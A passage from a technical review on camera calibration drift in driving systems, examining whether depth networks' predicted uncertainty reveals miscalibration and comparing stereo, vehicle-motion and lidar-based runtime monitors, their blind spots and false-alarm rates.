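Here μ is the predicted distance, D the true distance and σ² the predicted variance. The first term penalizes an error more when the predicted variance is small, and the second keeps the network from predicting a large variance everywhere. For a given error, the loss is lowest when σ² equals the squared error, so the network learns how large its errors tend to be on each kind of pixel. *On the uncertainty of self-supervised monocular depth estimation* (Poggi, Aleotti and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar loss for absolute errors.

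On the road, the true distance isn't available for comparison, so the network predicts the variance from the image's appearance. In *Bayesian Deep Neural Networks for Supervised Learning of Single-View Depth* (2021), this kind of uncertainty appeared mainly at the edges of objects and where the lighting changed sharply. A slightly turned camera captures the same edges and lighting, so this uncertainty may not reveal the drift.

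Suppose a stereo network on the example rig predicts a standard deviation of 0.5 pixels for the disparity of a car 50 m away, which corresponds to 2.5 m. If one camera then yaws inward by 0.1 degrees, the software places the car at 61 m. The disparity is wrong by 1.75 pixels, or 3.5 standard deviations. If the predicted uncertainty were right, an error that large would occur in about one pixel in 2,000. If the camera yaws outward instead, the software places the car at 43 m, which is wrong by 7 m, yet the uncertainty shrinks to 1.8 m because half a pixel corresponds to less distance at closer range.

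### Disagreement among networks

An ensemble is a set of networks trained separately for the same task. Poggi and colleagues trained eight, each on a random quarter of the training images. A cheaper method, dropout, runs one network several times with different connections switched off. In both cases the uncertainty is the variance of the N predictions around their mean:

u = (1/N) Σ (dᵢ − d̄)²

Networks tend to make similar predictions on the kinds of images they were trained on and different predictions on unfamiliar ones, so the spread of their predictions measures model uncertainty, which more training data could reduce. A predicted variance measures data uncertainty, which comes from the image itself.

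Every member of the ensemble receives images rectified with the same stored calibration. If the calibration error adds the same amount b to every prediction, it also adds b to the mean, so b cancels out of the formula. For example, five networks might estimate the car's disparity as 9.8, 9.9, 10.0, 10.1 and 10.2 pixels. After the inward yaw, they would estimate 8.05, 8.15, 8.25, 8.35 and 8.45. The standard deviation is 0.14 pixels in both cases.

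An outdated focal length has a similar effect because the software applies it after the networks run. If the outdated value makes every distance 6.5% too short, as in the stop-sign drive, it also makes the networks' disagreement in metres 6.5% smaller.

### The matching distribution

Many stereo networks assign a probability to each candidate disparity. These probabilities usually form one sharp peak for a bumper with a number plate, a nearly flat distribution for a blank wall, and several peaks for a row of railings. *Probabilistic Modeling of Disparity Uncertainty for Robust and Efficient Stereo Matching* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2024) derives data uncertainty from this distribution and estimates model uncertainty separately.

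Yaw moves the number plate's peak from 10 pixels to 8.25 but leaves it about as sharp. The sharp peak correctly reflects a good match, so it doesn't show that the distance is wrong.

*Robust Confidence Intervals in Stereo Matching using Possibility Theory* (2024) points out that a match can be very likely to be correct and still be far off if it is wrong. *Learning the Distribution of Errors in Stereo Matching* (2023) trains a network to predict the size of the disparity error. But if the training pairs are well calibrated, the network has no examples of yaw errors to learn from.

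One confidence measure could even give higher scores to networks that reproduce the yaw error. *Modeling Stereo-Confidence Out of the End-to-End Stereo-Matching Network via Disparity Plane Sweep* (2024) shifts the images sideways by known amounts and compares the predicted disparities with those the shifts should produce. The smaller the average difference, the higher the confidence. Yaw shifts the image in almost the same way, so a network that responds accurately to shifts gets high confidence and also includes the whole yaw error in its disparities.

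### Signs of drift that could raise uncertainty

Drift usually includes some pitch or roll, which misaligns image rows and can flatten the matching distribution, especially for thin objects such as poles. *CalQNet* (2021) trains a network to rate the calibration of a stereo pair from its rectified images, and a depth network's own uncertainty might respond to the same distortions. However, training on images warped to imitate calibration errors, as Yang and colleagues did, could remove this warning. If the network's error stays small on misaligned training pairs, it learns to predict a small variance for them.

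Unfamiliar images can also raise uncertainty. *Bayesian Deep Neural Networks for Supervised Learning of Single-View Depth* tests an ensemble trained on synthetic indoor scenes on a real photograph. Uncertainty was very high only for a person in the photograph, because the training scenes contained no people. The rest of the image was not very uncertain, although the camera was also new to the ensemble. One photograph is weak evidence, but it suggests that an ensemble's uncertainty rises more for unfamiliar objects than for unfamiliar cameras. A tilt of 0.1 degrees moves the horizon by less than 2 pixels, which is within the familiar range, since the horizon in KITTI images already moves by up to about 10 pixels as the car pitches.

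Disagreement between cues is a more promising sign of drift when the tilt is large. Suppose the size-based and ground-contact depth maps in *GVDepth* each have a standard deviation of 2.5 m for a car at 50 m. If the camera tilts up by 0.1 degrees, the size-based estimate stays at 50 m and the ground-contact estimate falls to 47.2 m. Adding the variance between the estimates to the predicted variance, as researchers do for ensembles, raises the standard deviation only to 2.9 m. After a tilt of 1 degree, the ground-contact estimate is 32 m and the combined standard deviation is 9.5 m. *GVDepth* uses the uncertainties only to weight the two maps, so it would not warn of the drift.

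A moving vehicle can also compare its own depth estimates over time. *UfM* (Sudhakar, Karaman and Sze, 2026) measures how much a single-camera network's depth maps of the same place disagree as the camera moves, and combines this disagreement with a predicted variance. On 100 indoor sequences unlike the training data, the combined uncertainty matched the actual errors better than an ensemble's did, with a statistical calibration error 24 to 28% lower.

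Sudhakar and colleagues warn that the method misses predictions that are consistently wrong. A yaw error on a stereo rig causes a consistent error in pixels, but the error in metres varies with distance. If the vehicle drives 10 m towards a stopped car 50 m away with an inward yaw error, the measured distance falls by 14 m, from 60.6 to 46.5 m. Combined with the correct movement of 10 m, these measurements place the same car in two positions 4 m apart. But the method assumes that the camera's movement is already known. If the vehicle calculates its movement from the same stereo pair, it may overestimate the movement too, and the disagreement could disappear.

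### The nearest experiments

No published experiment appears to perturb the calibration of a driving depth network and report both its depth error and its predicted uncertainty. The closest is a test of *GVDepth*, in which Koledić and colleagues added random noise to the camera extrinsics supplied for KITTI. They compared a version that uses only ground contact with the full version, which also uses a second cue.

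Error rose with the noise in both versions, but less in the full version. Koledić and colleagues conclude that the predicted uncertainty does not fully compensate for wrong calibration. They say this is to be expected, because the software converts the network's output to distances using extrinsics that the network does not estimate. They graph the errors but do not report the uncertainties.

As in the earlier example, a plain average of the two cues would already halve the error, so the smaller rise in error doesn't show that the network detected the noise. The network does react when the ground-contact cue is visibly missing. In one image, its uncertainty for that cue was much higher for a car whose contact with the road was out of sight. But the contact point is still visible after a small tilt, so this example doesn't show that the network's uncertainty would rise in that case.

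The second experiment, in *Adaptive Fusion of Single-View and Multi-View Depth for Autonomous Driving* (Cheng, Yin and colleagues, 2024), gave a depth network wrong camera movements between frames. The network estimates depth both from a single frame and by matching three consecutive frames, and predicts a confidence map for each estimate. To check the matching, it also makes a third map by warping the neighbouring frames onto the current one, using the estimated depth and the supplied movement. A mismatch with the current frame indicates an error in the depth or the movement. The network uses all three maps to combine the two estimates.

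Cheng and colleagues made the supplied rotations and translations up to 5% too large or too small. On DDAD, the average relative error rose from 9.5% to 17.5% for the matching estimate and from 9.2% to 16.4% for the combined estimate. The confidence maps therefore prevented little of the loss of accuracy, although the network had seen wrong movements in training. Its final error was about the same as that of two single-frame networks in the same paper (16.4% and 16.9%). The network may have switched to its single-frame estimate when the movements were badly wrong, but the paper does not report the confidence values needed to confirm this.

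The warping check cannot detect scale errors. If the supplied translation and the estimated depths are both 5% too long, the warped frames still match perfectly. A similar check on a stereo pair would miss a yaw error, because the measured disparity still identifies the right pixel in the other image.

Another option is to estimate the uncertainty of the calibration itself. *Uncertainty-Aware Online Extrinsic Calibration* (2025) does this for extrinsics estimated during driving, and its 99% intervals for pitch on KITTI were 0.66 degrees wide on average. On the example rig, a pitch error of half that width would change a ground-contact estimate of 50 m to 42 m or 62 m. Such an interval would include the example drift but is too wide to detect it.

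### How researchers score uncertainty

The usual test is whether the most uncertain pixels also have the largest errors. Poggi and colleagues sort the pixels in each image by uncertainty, remove the most uncertain 2% at a time, and recalculate the error of the rest. If the uncertainty is informative, the error falls. They compare the resulting curve with an ideal one, made by sorting the pixels by their true error. The area between the two curves is the area under the sparsification error (AUSE), and lower is better. A second score, the area under the random gain (AURG), measures the improvement over removing pixels at random.

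Even with ordinary calibration, how well uncertainty identifies errors depends heavily on how the network was trained. When trained on single-camera video, the eight-member ensemble had a random gain of 0.001 in relative error, so its uncertainty was almost useless for finding errors. When trained on stereo pairs, its gain was 0.029. Predicted variance did better in both cases, with gains of 0.020 and 0.036 respectively. *Revisiting Gradient-based Uncertainty for Monocular Depth Estimation* (2025) still compares methods this way.

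A good score is little evidence that a network's uncertainty reveals drift, because it depends only on how the uncertainty ranks pixels within an image. Dividing every uncertainty by ten, for example, would leave AUSE unchanged. *MonoProb* (2023) makes this point about both scores and proposes measures that compare the size of the uncertainty with the size of the error.

The table shows how misleading this can be on the example rig after an inward yaw of 0.1 degrees, assuming a disparity standard deviation of 0.5 pixels and no error other than the yaw.

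| True distance | Estimated distance | Standard deviation | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 10.4 m | 0.1 m | 0.4 m |
| 25 m | 27.4 m | 0.7 m | 2.4 m |
| 50 m | 60.6 m | 3.7 m | 10.6 m |
| 100 m | 154 m | 24 m | 54 m |

Every error is more than twice the standard deviation, but the pixels rank in the same order by uncertainty as by error. Removing the most uncertain pixels therefore removes the largest errors, so the AUSE would be zero, the best possible score.

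Some tests also remove calibration errors before scoring. Networks trained on single-camera video learn depth only up to an unknown scale, so Poggi and colleagues rescaled the predicted depth maps to match the true distances. An outdated focal length that multiplies every distance by the same factor would then add nothing to the measured error.

"Clean" data may also be miscalibrated. In the supplement to *GVDepth*, Koledić and colleagues report that their pitch estimates for KITTI fall into more than one group, which they attribute to inconsistent official intrinsics between recordings. This strengthens the earlier doubts about the dataset's calibration.

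The yaw test suggested for stereo networks could provide the missing evidence if engineers also recorded the predicted uncertainty and reported what share of true disparities lie within two predicted standard deviations of the estimate. With Gaussian errors and a standard deviation of 0.5 pixels, a yaw of 0.1 degrees would reduce that share from about 95% to 7%, unless the predicted uncertainty rose.

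### A camera health monitor from 2026

A separate network can assess the camera image instead of the depth estimate. *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis* (Aher, preprint, May 2026) describes one that estimates a camera's health from a single image. It checks for twelve kinds of degradation: fog, rain, snow, low light, motion blur, defocus blur, glare, vignetting (darkening towards the corners), sensor noise, exposure shift, compression artefacts and lens occlusion. It does not check for changes in where the camera points or how the camera maps directions to pixels.

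The monitor estimates a severity sᵢ from 0 to 1 for each degradation and combines them into a health score:

H = Π (1 − sᵢ)^kᵢ

The exponent kᵢ is larger for more dangerous degradations. Lens occlusion has an exponent of 1.84, so an occlusion of severity 0.3 lowers the score from 1 to 0.52, which counts as critical. Compression of the same severity lowers it only to 0.76. If a camera has turned but its image is clear, every severity should be 0 and the score should be 1.

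To measure how early the monitor warns, Aher increased the severity of each degradation in KITTI images in steps of 0.1. Aher counted a health score below 0.8 as a warning and a 20% drop in the accuracy of YOLOv8, an object detector, as a failure. The warning came 0.47 severity units before the failure on average, with a standard deviation of 0.25. The lead ranged from 0.1 for motion blur to 0.9 for compression. Because these leads are measured in severity rather than time, they do not show how many seconds a driver would have.

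The average covers only seven of the twelve degradations. For the other five (defocus blur, glare, vignetting, noise and exposure shift), the detector never reached the failure threshold, but the monitor still issued warnings. Aher regards these warnings as informative about camera health, although a driver could experience them as false alarms. The average confidence of YOLOv8's detections closely followed the detector's accuracy but gave no warning before failure.

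Aher trained the monitor only on simulated degradations. On real images of fog, rain and snow, it identified the weather with a balanced accuracy of 84.2%, but these images have no measured camera health to check the score against. The experiments test object detection, not depth. The monitor also uses one frame at a time, which makes slow changes harder to notice. Aher lists lens misalignment and long-term sensor ageing among the faults the monitor does not cover. Adding misalignment as a thirteenth category would probably not be enough, because the monitor receives only the image and has no stored calibration to compare it with.

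## Monitors that detect miscalibration on the road

A depth network's own uncertainty is a poor indicator of calibration drift, so a vehicle needs a separate runtime monitor that checks during driving whether the stored calibration still holds. With a stereo pair, the monitor can compare the two images. Other monitors check the calibration against the vehicle's own motion, lidar, or a network that has learned what correctly calibrated images look like.

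### Matched points in a stereo pair

When the left camera sees a point, the point lies along one line of sight. The right camera sees that line of sight as a line in its image, and the stored calibration determines where the line should be. The epipolar residual is the distance in pixels between this line and the point's match in the right image. In rectified images the line is a row, so the residual is the difference between the point's row in the left image and its match's row in the right.

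The two lines of sight and the baseline form a triangle, so they lie in one plane. One of the equations that Zhao and colleagues list for self-calibration expresses this as

pₗ · (t × Rpᵣ) = 0

Here pₗ and pᵣ are the directions from the left and right cameras to the same point, R is the rotation between the cameras, and t is the baseline. If R is out of date, the left side of the equation is no longer zero. Software can then re-estimate the rotation by searching for the R and t that bring the left side closest to zero over many matches. Some matches are wrong, so the software usually looks for a solution that fits most of them and discards or gives less weight to the rest. Zhao and colleagues also average the estimates from many image pairs.

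The matches do not determine the length of the baseline. The equation still holds if t is doubled, so Zhao and colleagues set its length to 1. The new estimate therefore has five numbers, three for the rotation and two for the direction of the baseline. The length still has to come from the stored calibration.

Because yaw leaves little trace in the rows, estimating it takes more matches. Suppose each match on the example rig has a random row error of 0.5 pixels, and the matches are spread evenly over an image that extends 500 pixels from the centre in each direction. A turn of ψ radians causes a typical residual of about fψ if it is pitch, but only about fψ/12 if it is yaw. With N matches, the standard error of the yaw estimate is roughly

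12 × 0.5 / (f√N) radians

The error in the yaw estimate is 0.034 degrees for 100 matches and 0.011 degrees for 1,000, so a single image pair could in principle reveal a yaw of 0.1 degrees. The error will usually be larger on a real road, because yaw changes a point's row most in the corners of the image, which often contain only sky or plain road and provide few matches. Errors in the stored lens distortion also move points near the corners, which can add false yaw to the estimate.

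Some kinds of drift make the distances wrong without causing any row error. If both cameras' focal lengths grow by the same percentage, matching points move away from the image centre but still share a row. A sideways shift of one camera's image centre also leaves the rows aligned. A change in only one camera's focal length is easier to detect, because a 1% increase moves a point 500 rows from the centre by 5 rows.

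### Online rectification and the virtual camera

Online rectification uses the fresh calibration estimate to correct the images while the vehicle drives. In Peng and colleagues' VirtualRect, a network finds matching points, a solver estimates the rotation, and the software warps both images so that the rows line up. VirtualRect left an average vertical flow of 0.55 pixels on the semi-truck recordings and 0.43 pixels on simulated drives, compared with 0.59 and 0.52 pixels for Gong and colleagues' method.

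Simulation also provides the true camera angles. On the simulated drives, VirtualRect's average yaw error was 0.016 degrees, and its pitch and roll errors were about 0.001 degrees each. On a second synthetic dataset, the yaw error was 0.111 degrees, and the pitch and roll errors were at most 0.014 degrees. Yaw therefore accounts for most of the remaining error, as the geometry predicts. On the example rig, a yaw error of 0.016 degrees would make an object at 50 m appear at 49 m or 51 m, depending on the direction of the error. An error of 0.111 degrees would make it appear at 42 m or 62 m, which is slightly worse than leaving the example drift uncorrected.

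Aligning the rows is only half of the correction. The warped images no longer correspond to either physical camera but to a virtual one, with its own focal length and image centre. VirtualRect can enlarge or shrink both images by up to about 8% and shift them vertically by up to 16 pixels, for example to keep more of the scene in view. The rows stay aligned, but the disparities grow or shrink with the images. The software must therefore calculate distance with the virtual camera's focal length f*:

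Z = f*B/d

If VirtualRect enlarges the example rig's images by 8%, the disparity of a car at 50 m grows from 10 to 10.8 pixels. The computed distance is still 50 m with the updated virtual focal length of 1,080 pixels, but it falls to 46.3 m with the old value of 1,000 pixels.

Peng and colleagues measured this effect on the simulated drives with DLNR, one of the learned matchers from the semi-truck tests. Without the final adjustment, the average depth error was 1.61 m. With the adjustment and the matching virtual focal length, it fell only slightly, to 1.50 m. Using the old focal length with the same adjusted images doubled the error to 3.00 m. A check of row alignment could not have caught the wrong focal length, because the images were the same in both cases.

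The team also tested VirtualRect on 155 simulated sequences of 1,000 frames each, in which the right camera gradually turned by a random amount of up to 0.01 degrees per frame about each axis. Compared with undrifted calibration, depth error was 0.25 m higher with VirtualRect and 0.51 m higher with TESO, a method that tracks stereo calibration over time. VirtualRect did better even though it processed each image pair separately. The baseline stayed fixed in this test, and VirtualRect assumes that the stored intrinsics are correct.

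That assumption may not hold even for KITTI. Moravec, Šára and Sugimoto (2026), in *TESO*, found systematic inconsistencies in the dataset's stereo extrinsics. Measures of row alignment and depth also conflicted, which they attribute partly to wrong intrinsics. When they corrected the reference calibration, TESO's yaw precision improved twentyfold to 0.025 degrees. On the example rig, a yaw error of that size makes an object at 50 m appear to be at about 48 m or 52 m.

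In *StereoGeo*, Meddour, Macario Barros and Gouy-Pailler (2026) trained a network to estimate the baseline length, using simulated stereo pairs with baselines between about 0.2 and 0.7 m. On KITTI, its average error in the relative position of the cameras was 0.40 m, nearly as long as the example rig's baseline. Its average rotation error was 0.57 degrees.

The rotation error varied little from image to image, with a standard deviation of 0.094 degrees. If it also stays the same over a rig's lifetime, a monitor could subtract it and look for changes. But the spread would also be small if the network estimated nearly the same rotation however the cameras were turned. Only a test with deliberately turned cameras could rule this out.

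### Networks trained on simulated miscalibration

Another approach is to train a network to recognise the effects of wrong calibration in an image. This needs many examples of miscalibrated cameras, and recalibrating a camera after each deliberate change takes a long time. In *Learning Camera Miscalibration Detection*, Cramariuc, Petrov and colleagues at ETH Zurich (2020) created the examples in software. They took raw images from a calibrated camera, randomly changed its intrinsic values, and used the changed values to correct the lens distortion. They varied the focal length from −5% to +20%, the image centre by up to 5%, and the distortion values by up to 15%.

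The network learned to estimate how far the wrong numbers had displaced the average pixel:

δ = (1/N) Σ |M(p) − M′(p)|

For each of the N pixels p in the corrected image, M(p) is its source position in the raw image under the correct intrinsics, and M′(p) is the position under the wrong ones. The network receives neither position, so it has to detect the error from regularities in the scene, such as the shapes of walls and street lamps.

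The simulation reverses what happens on the road, where the camera changes and the stored calibration values stay the same. Cramariuc and colleagues simulated both cases with artificial points. When the stored values changed, δ was a good measure of the resulting error in the points' positions. When the camera changed, the same δ could correspond to errors of different sizes. A network that predicts δ well may therefore be less accurate at judging the error caused by real drift.

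The team trained a separate network for each camera, because the network learns what correctly processed images from that camera look like. The choice of reference calibration therefore matters. KITTI supplies a different calibration for each recording day, and the values vary more for one of its two colour cameras than for the other. The network trained on the more consistent camera also worked on the other one, but the reverse was not true. On nuScenes, a network trained on the front camera in Boston also worked on two neighbouring cameras and on the front camera in Singapore. All of these cameras had nearly the same intrinsics, so the network may depend more on the intrinsics than on the particular camera.

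These networks are least reliable when the calibration error is small, as it is at the start of gradual drift. Cramariuc and colleagues found that estimates were biased when the true error was close to zero, partly because few training examples had errors that small.

*CalQNet*, also from ETH Zurich, applied the same idea to the extrinsics of stereo pairs a year later. For KITTI, the researchers shifted the stored camera position by up to 7.5 cm along each axis, rotated it by up to 4.3 degrees about each axis, and rectified the images again with these wrong values. The network predicts a score that is 0 for correct calibration and 1 for an error of 5 cm and 2.9 degrees on every axis. On new KITTI scenes, the standard deviation of its prediction error was 0.13. A rotation of 0.1 degrees is a twenty-ninth of 2.9 degrees, so its effect on the score would be too small to distinguish from the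 prediction error. An error in the baseline length barely changes even the true score. Each stereo rig again needs its own network.

The researchers then calculated how well the score predicted whether ORB-SLAM2, a program that estimates a vehicle's path from images, would stay within a chosen error limit. They report an accuracy of 62% and a precision of 99% on KITTI, and 86% and 97% on EuRoC, a dataset recorded by a small drone. They interpret the high precision as few unnecessary recalibrations, but they define a "positive" as a run that the monitor judges to be well calibrated. The 99% precision therefore means that nearly all such runs stayed within the limit, and most of the mistakes on KITTI were unnecessary alarms. The paper's figures do not establish how often the monitor would raise a false alarm.

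### Vehicle motion as a reference

If an entire stereo rig turns as a unit, or the vehicle has only one forward camera, there is no mismatch between two images to detect. A monitor can then use the vehicle's motion as the reference. When a car drives straight ahead, the scene appears to spread out from one point in the image, which marks the direction of travel. The position of that point gives the camera's yaw and pitch relative to the vehicle. A pitch change of 0.1 degrees moves the point about 1.75 pixels on the example rig.

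*A Generic Vehicle-to-Sensor Calibration Framework* (Hu, Yoo and colleagues) describes a method based on this effect. The method estimates the camera's movement between two frames and calculates where the direction of travel appears in each. The two positions coincide on a straight road and separate in a curve in proportion to the turn. The method gives most weight to frames in which they nearly coincide. It uses the curves to find the horizon, because the positions spread out along it when the car turns on flat ground. The slope of the horizon gives the camera's roll.

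In a test with six cameras in an urban neighbourhood, the median errors were 0.09 degrees in pitch, 0.17 in roll and 0.24 in yaw. If an object's distance is estimated at 50 m from where it touches the ground, a pitch error of 0.09 degrees would change the estimate to 47.5 m or 52.8 m, depending on the direction of the error. A yaw error of 0.24 degrees would shift the same object sideways by 21 cm.

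In 60 five-minute drives, the method's pitch and yaw estimates converged after about 33 seconds and its roll estimate after 2 minutes and 46 seconds. Roll takes longer because cars spend less time turning. Estimates counted as converged when they were within 0.5 degrees of the drive's final estimate, so detecting a change of 0.1 degrees would probably take longer.

Passengers also tilt the camera relative to the road. Hu and colleagues found that changing who sat where altered the camera's pitch by up to 0.40 degrees and its roll by up to 0.29 degrees. A distance estimate based on ground contact should account for this tilt, but a monitor designed to detect a loose bracket could wrongly report a passenger in the back seat as a drift four times as large as the example. The monitor would have to check for changes that persist over many drives with different loads.

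On KITTI, Hu and colleagues estimated an average pitch of about 0.63 degrees on one recording day and 0.92 on another, with a standard deviation of less than 0.1 degrees between drives on the same day. They take the difference as a sign that the angle between camera and vehicle changes easily. The difference is large enough to detect, but the images do not show whether the camera moved in its mount or the whole car sat differently.

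A vehicle could also, in principle, estimate relative yaw by running the method on both cameras of a stereo pair and comparing the results. Hu and colleagues checked yaw estimates from two KITTI cameras against the dataset's relative calibration over nine drives and found an average disagreement of 0.08 degrees and a maximum of 0.19 degrees. On the example rig, a relative yaw error of 0.08 degrees could make an object at 50 m appear to be at 58 m, so this comparison is too coarse to protect stereo depth.

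### Lidar as a reference

Lidar measures positions without using the camera, so it can serve as a reference for checking the camera's pose. Software uses the stored calibration to project the lidar points into the image. If the camera has turned, points from the edge of a parked car may appear in the image on the road behind it.

*Online Camera-LiDAR Calibration Monitoring and Rotational Drift Tracking* (Moravec and Šára, 2024) distinguishes monitoring, which checks whether the stored calibration is still valid, from tracking, which follows the drift. The monitor applies a fixed grid of small changes to the stored calibration and measures how well the lidar points fit the image after each one. If the stored calibration is right, nearly every change worsens the fit, so the share of changes that do indicates how far the calibration can be trusted. The monitor needs no data from earlier frames.

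To test the tracker, the pair simulated drift of up to 0.03 degrees per frame on 545 sequences from Waymo's public driving dataset. According to their poster, *On-line Calibration Monitoring and Tracking*, the average yaw error was 0.035 degrees when the software first selected suitable frames. They also tested the monitor on a KITTI drive in which the calibration really changed. The monitor's score correlated at −0.77 with ORB-SLAM2's position error, so low scores usually coincided with large errors. This is one of the few tests on real drift, but it covers only one drive. In *High-recall calibration monitoring for stereo cameras* (2024), they apply monitoring to stereo pairs.

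A simpler monitor only classifies the calibration as good or bad. Tahiraj, Swadiryus and colleagues (2025), in *Cal or No Cal?*, trained one network on camera images and another on projected lidar points. Training makes the two networks' features at each pixel similar when the sensors are aligned and different when they are misaligned. A third network uses these features to classify the calibration.

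The team labelled rotation errors of up to 0.3 degrees as "calibrated" and errors of 0.5 to 5 degrees as "miscalibrated". In the tests, they treated errors of up to 0.1 degrees as harmless noise, so the monitor is designed not to flag the example drift. It detected 98% of the rotation errors between 0.5 and 1 degree and raised no false alarms on the KITTI test drive. It also detected 88 to 93% of errors in the intrinsics, although it was not trained on any. But the smallest of those errors were 3 to 5%, and the network cannot distinguish them from a rotated camera.

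The most sensitive alarm is part of a system for long-range trucks. Xia, Fadadu and colleagues (2024) at Aurora, a self-driving truck company, describe it in *Robust Long-Range Perception Against Sensor Misalignment in Autonomous Vehicles*. They note that a misalignment of 5 milliradians, about 0.29 degrees, shifts the apparent position of an object 450 m away by 2.25 m, enough to place a vehicle in the wrong lane. The example drift would shift it by 0.8 m at the same distance.

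One object detector has an additional output that estimates the roll, pitch and yaw between lidar and camera, along with the uncertainty of each estimate. Its developers trained it on lidar data rotated by up to 1 degree. The software collects estimates for 5 seconds, discards those with an uncertainty above 0.3 degrees, and takes a weighted average of the rest. The average error was 0.014 degrees for yaw, 0.029 for pitch and 0.045 for roll.

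With the alarm threshold at 0.1 degrees, the system detected 96.5% of larger misalignments, and 98.6% of its alarms were correct. These rates partly reflect the test cases. The team injected errors between −1 and 1 degree in steps of 0.1, so most were well above the threshold. If the team counted each axis separately, 18 of the 21 possible values exceeded the threshold. The reported rates would then imply false alarms in about 8% of the remaining cases, although many of these false alarms were probably for errors of exactly 0.1 degrees.

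The accuracy also depends on Aurora's hardware. Its cameras have 8 megapixels and a field of view of only 30 degrees. If the images are about 3,840 pixels wide, as is common at that resolution, a turn of 0.1 degrees moves the image by about 13 pixels, compared with 1.75 on the example rig. On Waymo's data, with injected miscalibrations of up to 5 degrees, the average error was 0.07 degrees in yaw, 0.25 in pitch and 0.31 in roll, so an alarm at 0.1 degrees would be much less reliable there.

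Xia and colleagues also found previously unnoticed misalignments in their own manually curated dataset. They do not report how many there were or how large they were, but the finding shows that even people who build such systems can miss real misalignment.

Lidar can also check stereo distances directly, which covers some of the drift that row alignment misses. A yaw error or a sideways shift of the image centre adds a nearly constant amount b to every disparity. An error in the baseline length or in both focal lengths multiplies every disparity by a factor a:

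measured disparity = a × expected disparity + b

The software calculates the expected disparity from the lidar distance and the stored calibration. It then uses objects at two or more distances to estimate a and b in the equation measured disparity = a × expected disparity + b. For example, after 0.1 degrees of inward yaw on the example rig, objects at 25 m and 50 m have disparities of 18.25 and 8.25 pixels instead of 20 and 10, which gives a = 1 and b = −1.75. The software can then correct the distances without knowing which part of the camera changed. A car without lidar could in principle use radar in the same way, but it would have to ensure that the radar and camera were measuring the same object.

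### Detection limits and blind spots

The table compares the monitors. The error figures come from different datasets and cameras, so they give only a rough idea of which monitor is more sensitive.

| Monitor | Evidence on small errors | Delay | Error rates | Drift it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues (stereo rows) | Average yaw error of 0.016° and 0.111° on two synthetic datasets | 0.1 s | None, because it corrects images without raising an alarm | Baseline length, equal changes in both focal lengths, sideways shift of an image centre, turn of the whole rig |
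| Cramariuc and colleagues (one image) | Biased for errors near zero | One image | None, because it estimates the size of the error | Any change in the extrinsics |
| *CalQNet* (stereo images) | 0.1° is within its noise | One image pair | Accuracy of 62% on KITTI and 86% on EuRoC | Baseline length, small turns, turn of the whole rig |
| Hu and colleagues (vehicle motion) | Median error of 0.09° in pitch, 0.17° in roll and 0.24° in yaw | 33 s for pitch and yaw, 2 min 46 s for roll | None, because it estimates angles | Changes in camera position; confuses a loose camera with a change of load |
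| Tahiraj and colleagues (lidar) | Detects 98% of turns between 0.5° and 1° | 0.03 s | No false alarms on one KITTI drive | Turns of up to 0.3°, which it learns to accept |
| Moravec and Šára (lidar) | Average yaw error of 0.035° when tracking | Monitor works on single frames | None on the poster | A turn of camera and lidar together |
| Xia and colleagues (lidar) | Alarm threshold of 0.1° | 5 s | Detects 96.5%; 98.6% of alarms correct | Changes in intrinsics or position, a turn of camera and lidar together |

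The short delays are computing times on powerful graphics processors, and a vehicle's computer may take longer. A monitor may also need many frames before its alarms are reliable.

All three lidar monitors can miss a turned roof rack if it carries both the camera and the lidar, because the sensors stay aligned with each other. As *FlowCalib* notes, a misalignment between the sensors also does not show which one moved. Combining lidar with vehicle motion would help, because motion gives a separate angle for each sensor. But the yaw error of 0.24 degrees that Hu and colleagues measured is too large to identify which sensor caused a misalignment of 0.1 degrees.

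Most of the tests simulated drift by changing the stored calibration values or the lidar data. Peng and colleagues know of no real dataset in which the calibration changes and the true calibration and depth are recorded for each frame. Without one, researchers can't measure how often these monitors would miss real drift.

### False alarms when drift is rare

A monitor with low error rates can still raise mostly false alarms, because calibration drift is rare. Suppose harmful drift is present in 1 of every 1,000 drives, and a monitor detects it 95% of the time but raises a false alarm in 1% of drives with good calibration. About 91% of its alarms would then be false. The rates in this example are assumptions, since nobody has published reliable figures for how often camera calibration drifts in cars.

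In 100,000 drives, 100 have drift and the monitor detects 95 of them. Of the 99,900 drives with good calibration, 1% cause a false alarm, which is 999. The share of alarms that are true is therefore

95 / (95 + 999) ≈ 9%

About ten of every eleven alarms are false. Raising the detection rate to 100% barely helps, because it adds only five true alarms. Reducing the false alarm rate to 0.01% leaves about 10 false alarms, so about 90% of alarms are true.

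The same arithmetic means that precision in a test can be misleading if miscalibration is rarer on the road. Tahiraj and colleagues compared their monitor with an earlier one that detected 99.96% of turns between 0.5 and 1 degree, with a precision of 78%. About half of the test frames were miscalibrated, so the reported figures imply that the earlier monitor raised a false alarm on about 27% of the well-calibrated frames. If only 1 in 1,000 frames were miscalibrated, fewer than 1 in 200 of its alarms would be true.

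Even a test without false alarms may be too short to show that a monitor's false alarm rate is acceptable. The KITTI test drive has 4,541 frames. If the frames were independent, a monitor with a true false alarm rate of 0.07% would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms. At 10 frames per second, that rate would produce about 24 false alarms per hour. But neighbouring frames look alike, so a single drive provides even less evidence.

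A monitor using Aurora's 5-second windows also makes 720 decisions per hour. To limit false alarms to 1% of one-hour drives, it could raise one in only about 0.0014% of windows, again assuming that windows are independent.

Repeating the check can help because lasting drift appears in every frame, while many false alarms have temporary causes, such as an empty road with few edges. In the example, if a second check had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first, about 90% of double alarms would be true. However, both checks would detect real drift only 90% of the time. Two checks on the same stretch of road may well make the same mistake. A second check is more likely to be independent if it uses a different reference, such as vehicle motion after a lidar alarm.

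### What the vehicle can do after an alarm

With so many false alarms, an immediate emergency stop would often create unnecessary danger. A first alarm is better used to start a more thorough check. Cramariuc and colleagues intended their network to be used this way, running occasionally to determine whether a more demanding recalibration is worthwhile. Tahiraj and colleagues suggest that an alarm could also change how the vehicle combines its sensors, for example by making it rely less on the camera.

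Xia and colleagues list slowing down and stopping on the shoulder as possible responses. Slowing down is particularly effective against a stereo yaw error, because a slower vehicle needs less distance to stop and the distance error grows roughly with the square of the distance. Suppose the vehicle reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s². At 20 m/s it needs 43 m to stop. After an inward yaw of 0.1 degrees on the example rig, an obstacle that appears 43 m away is about 38 m away, so a vehicle that starts to react then is almost 6 m short of the distance it needs. At 10 m/s it needs 13 m, and the shortfall is 0.6 m.

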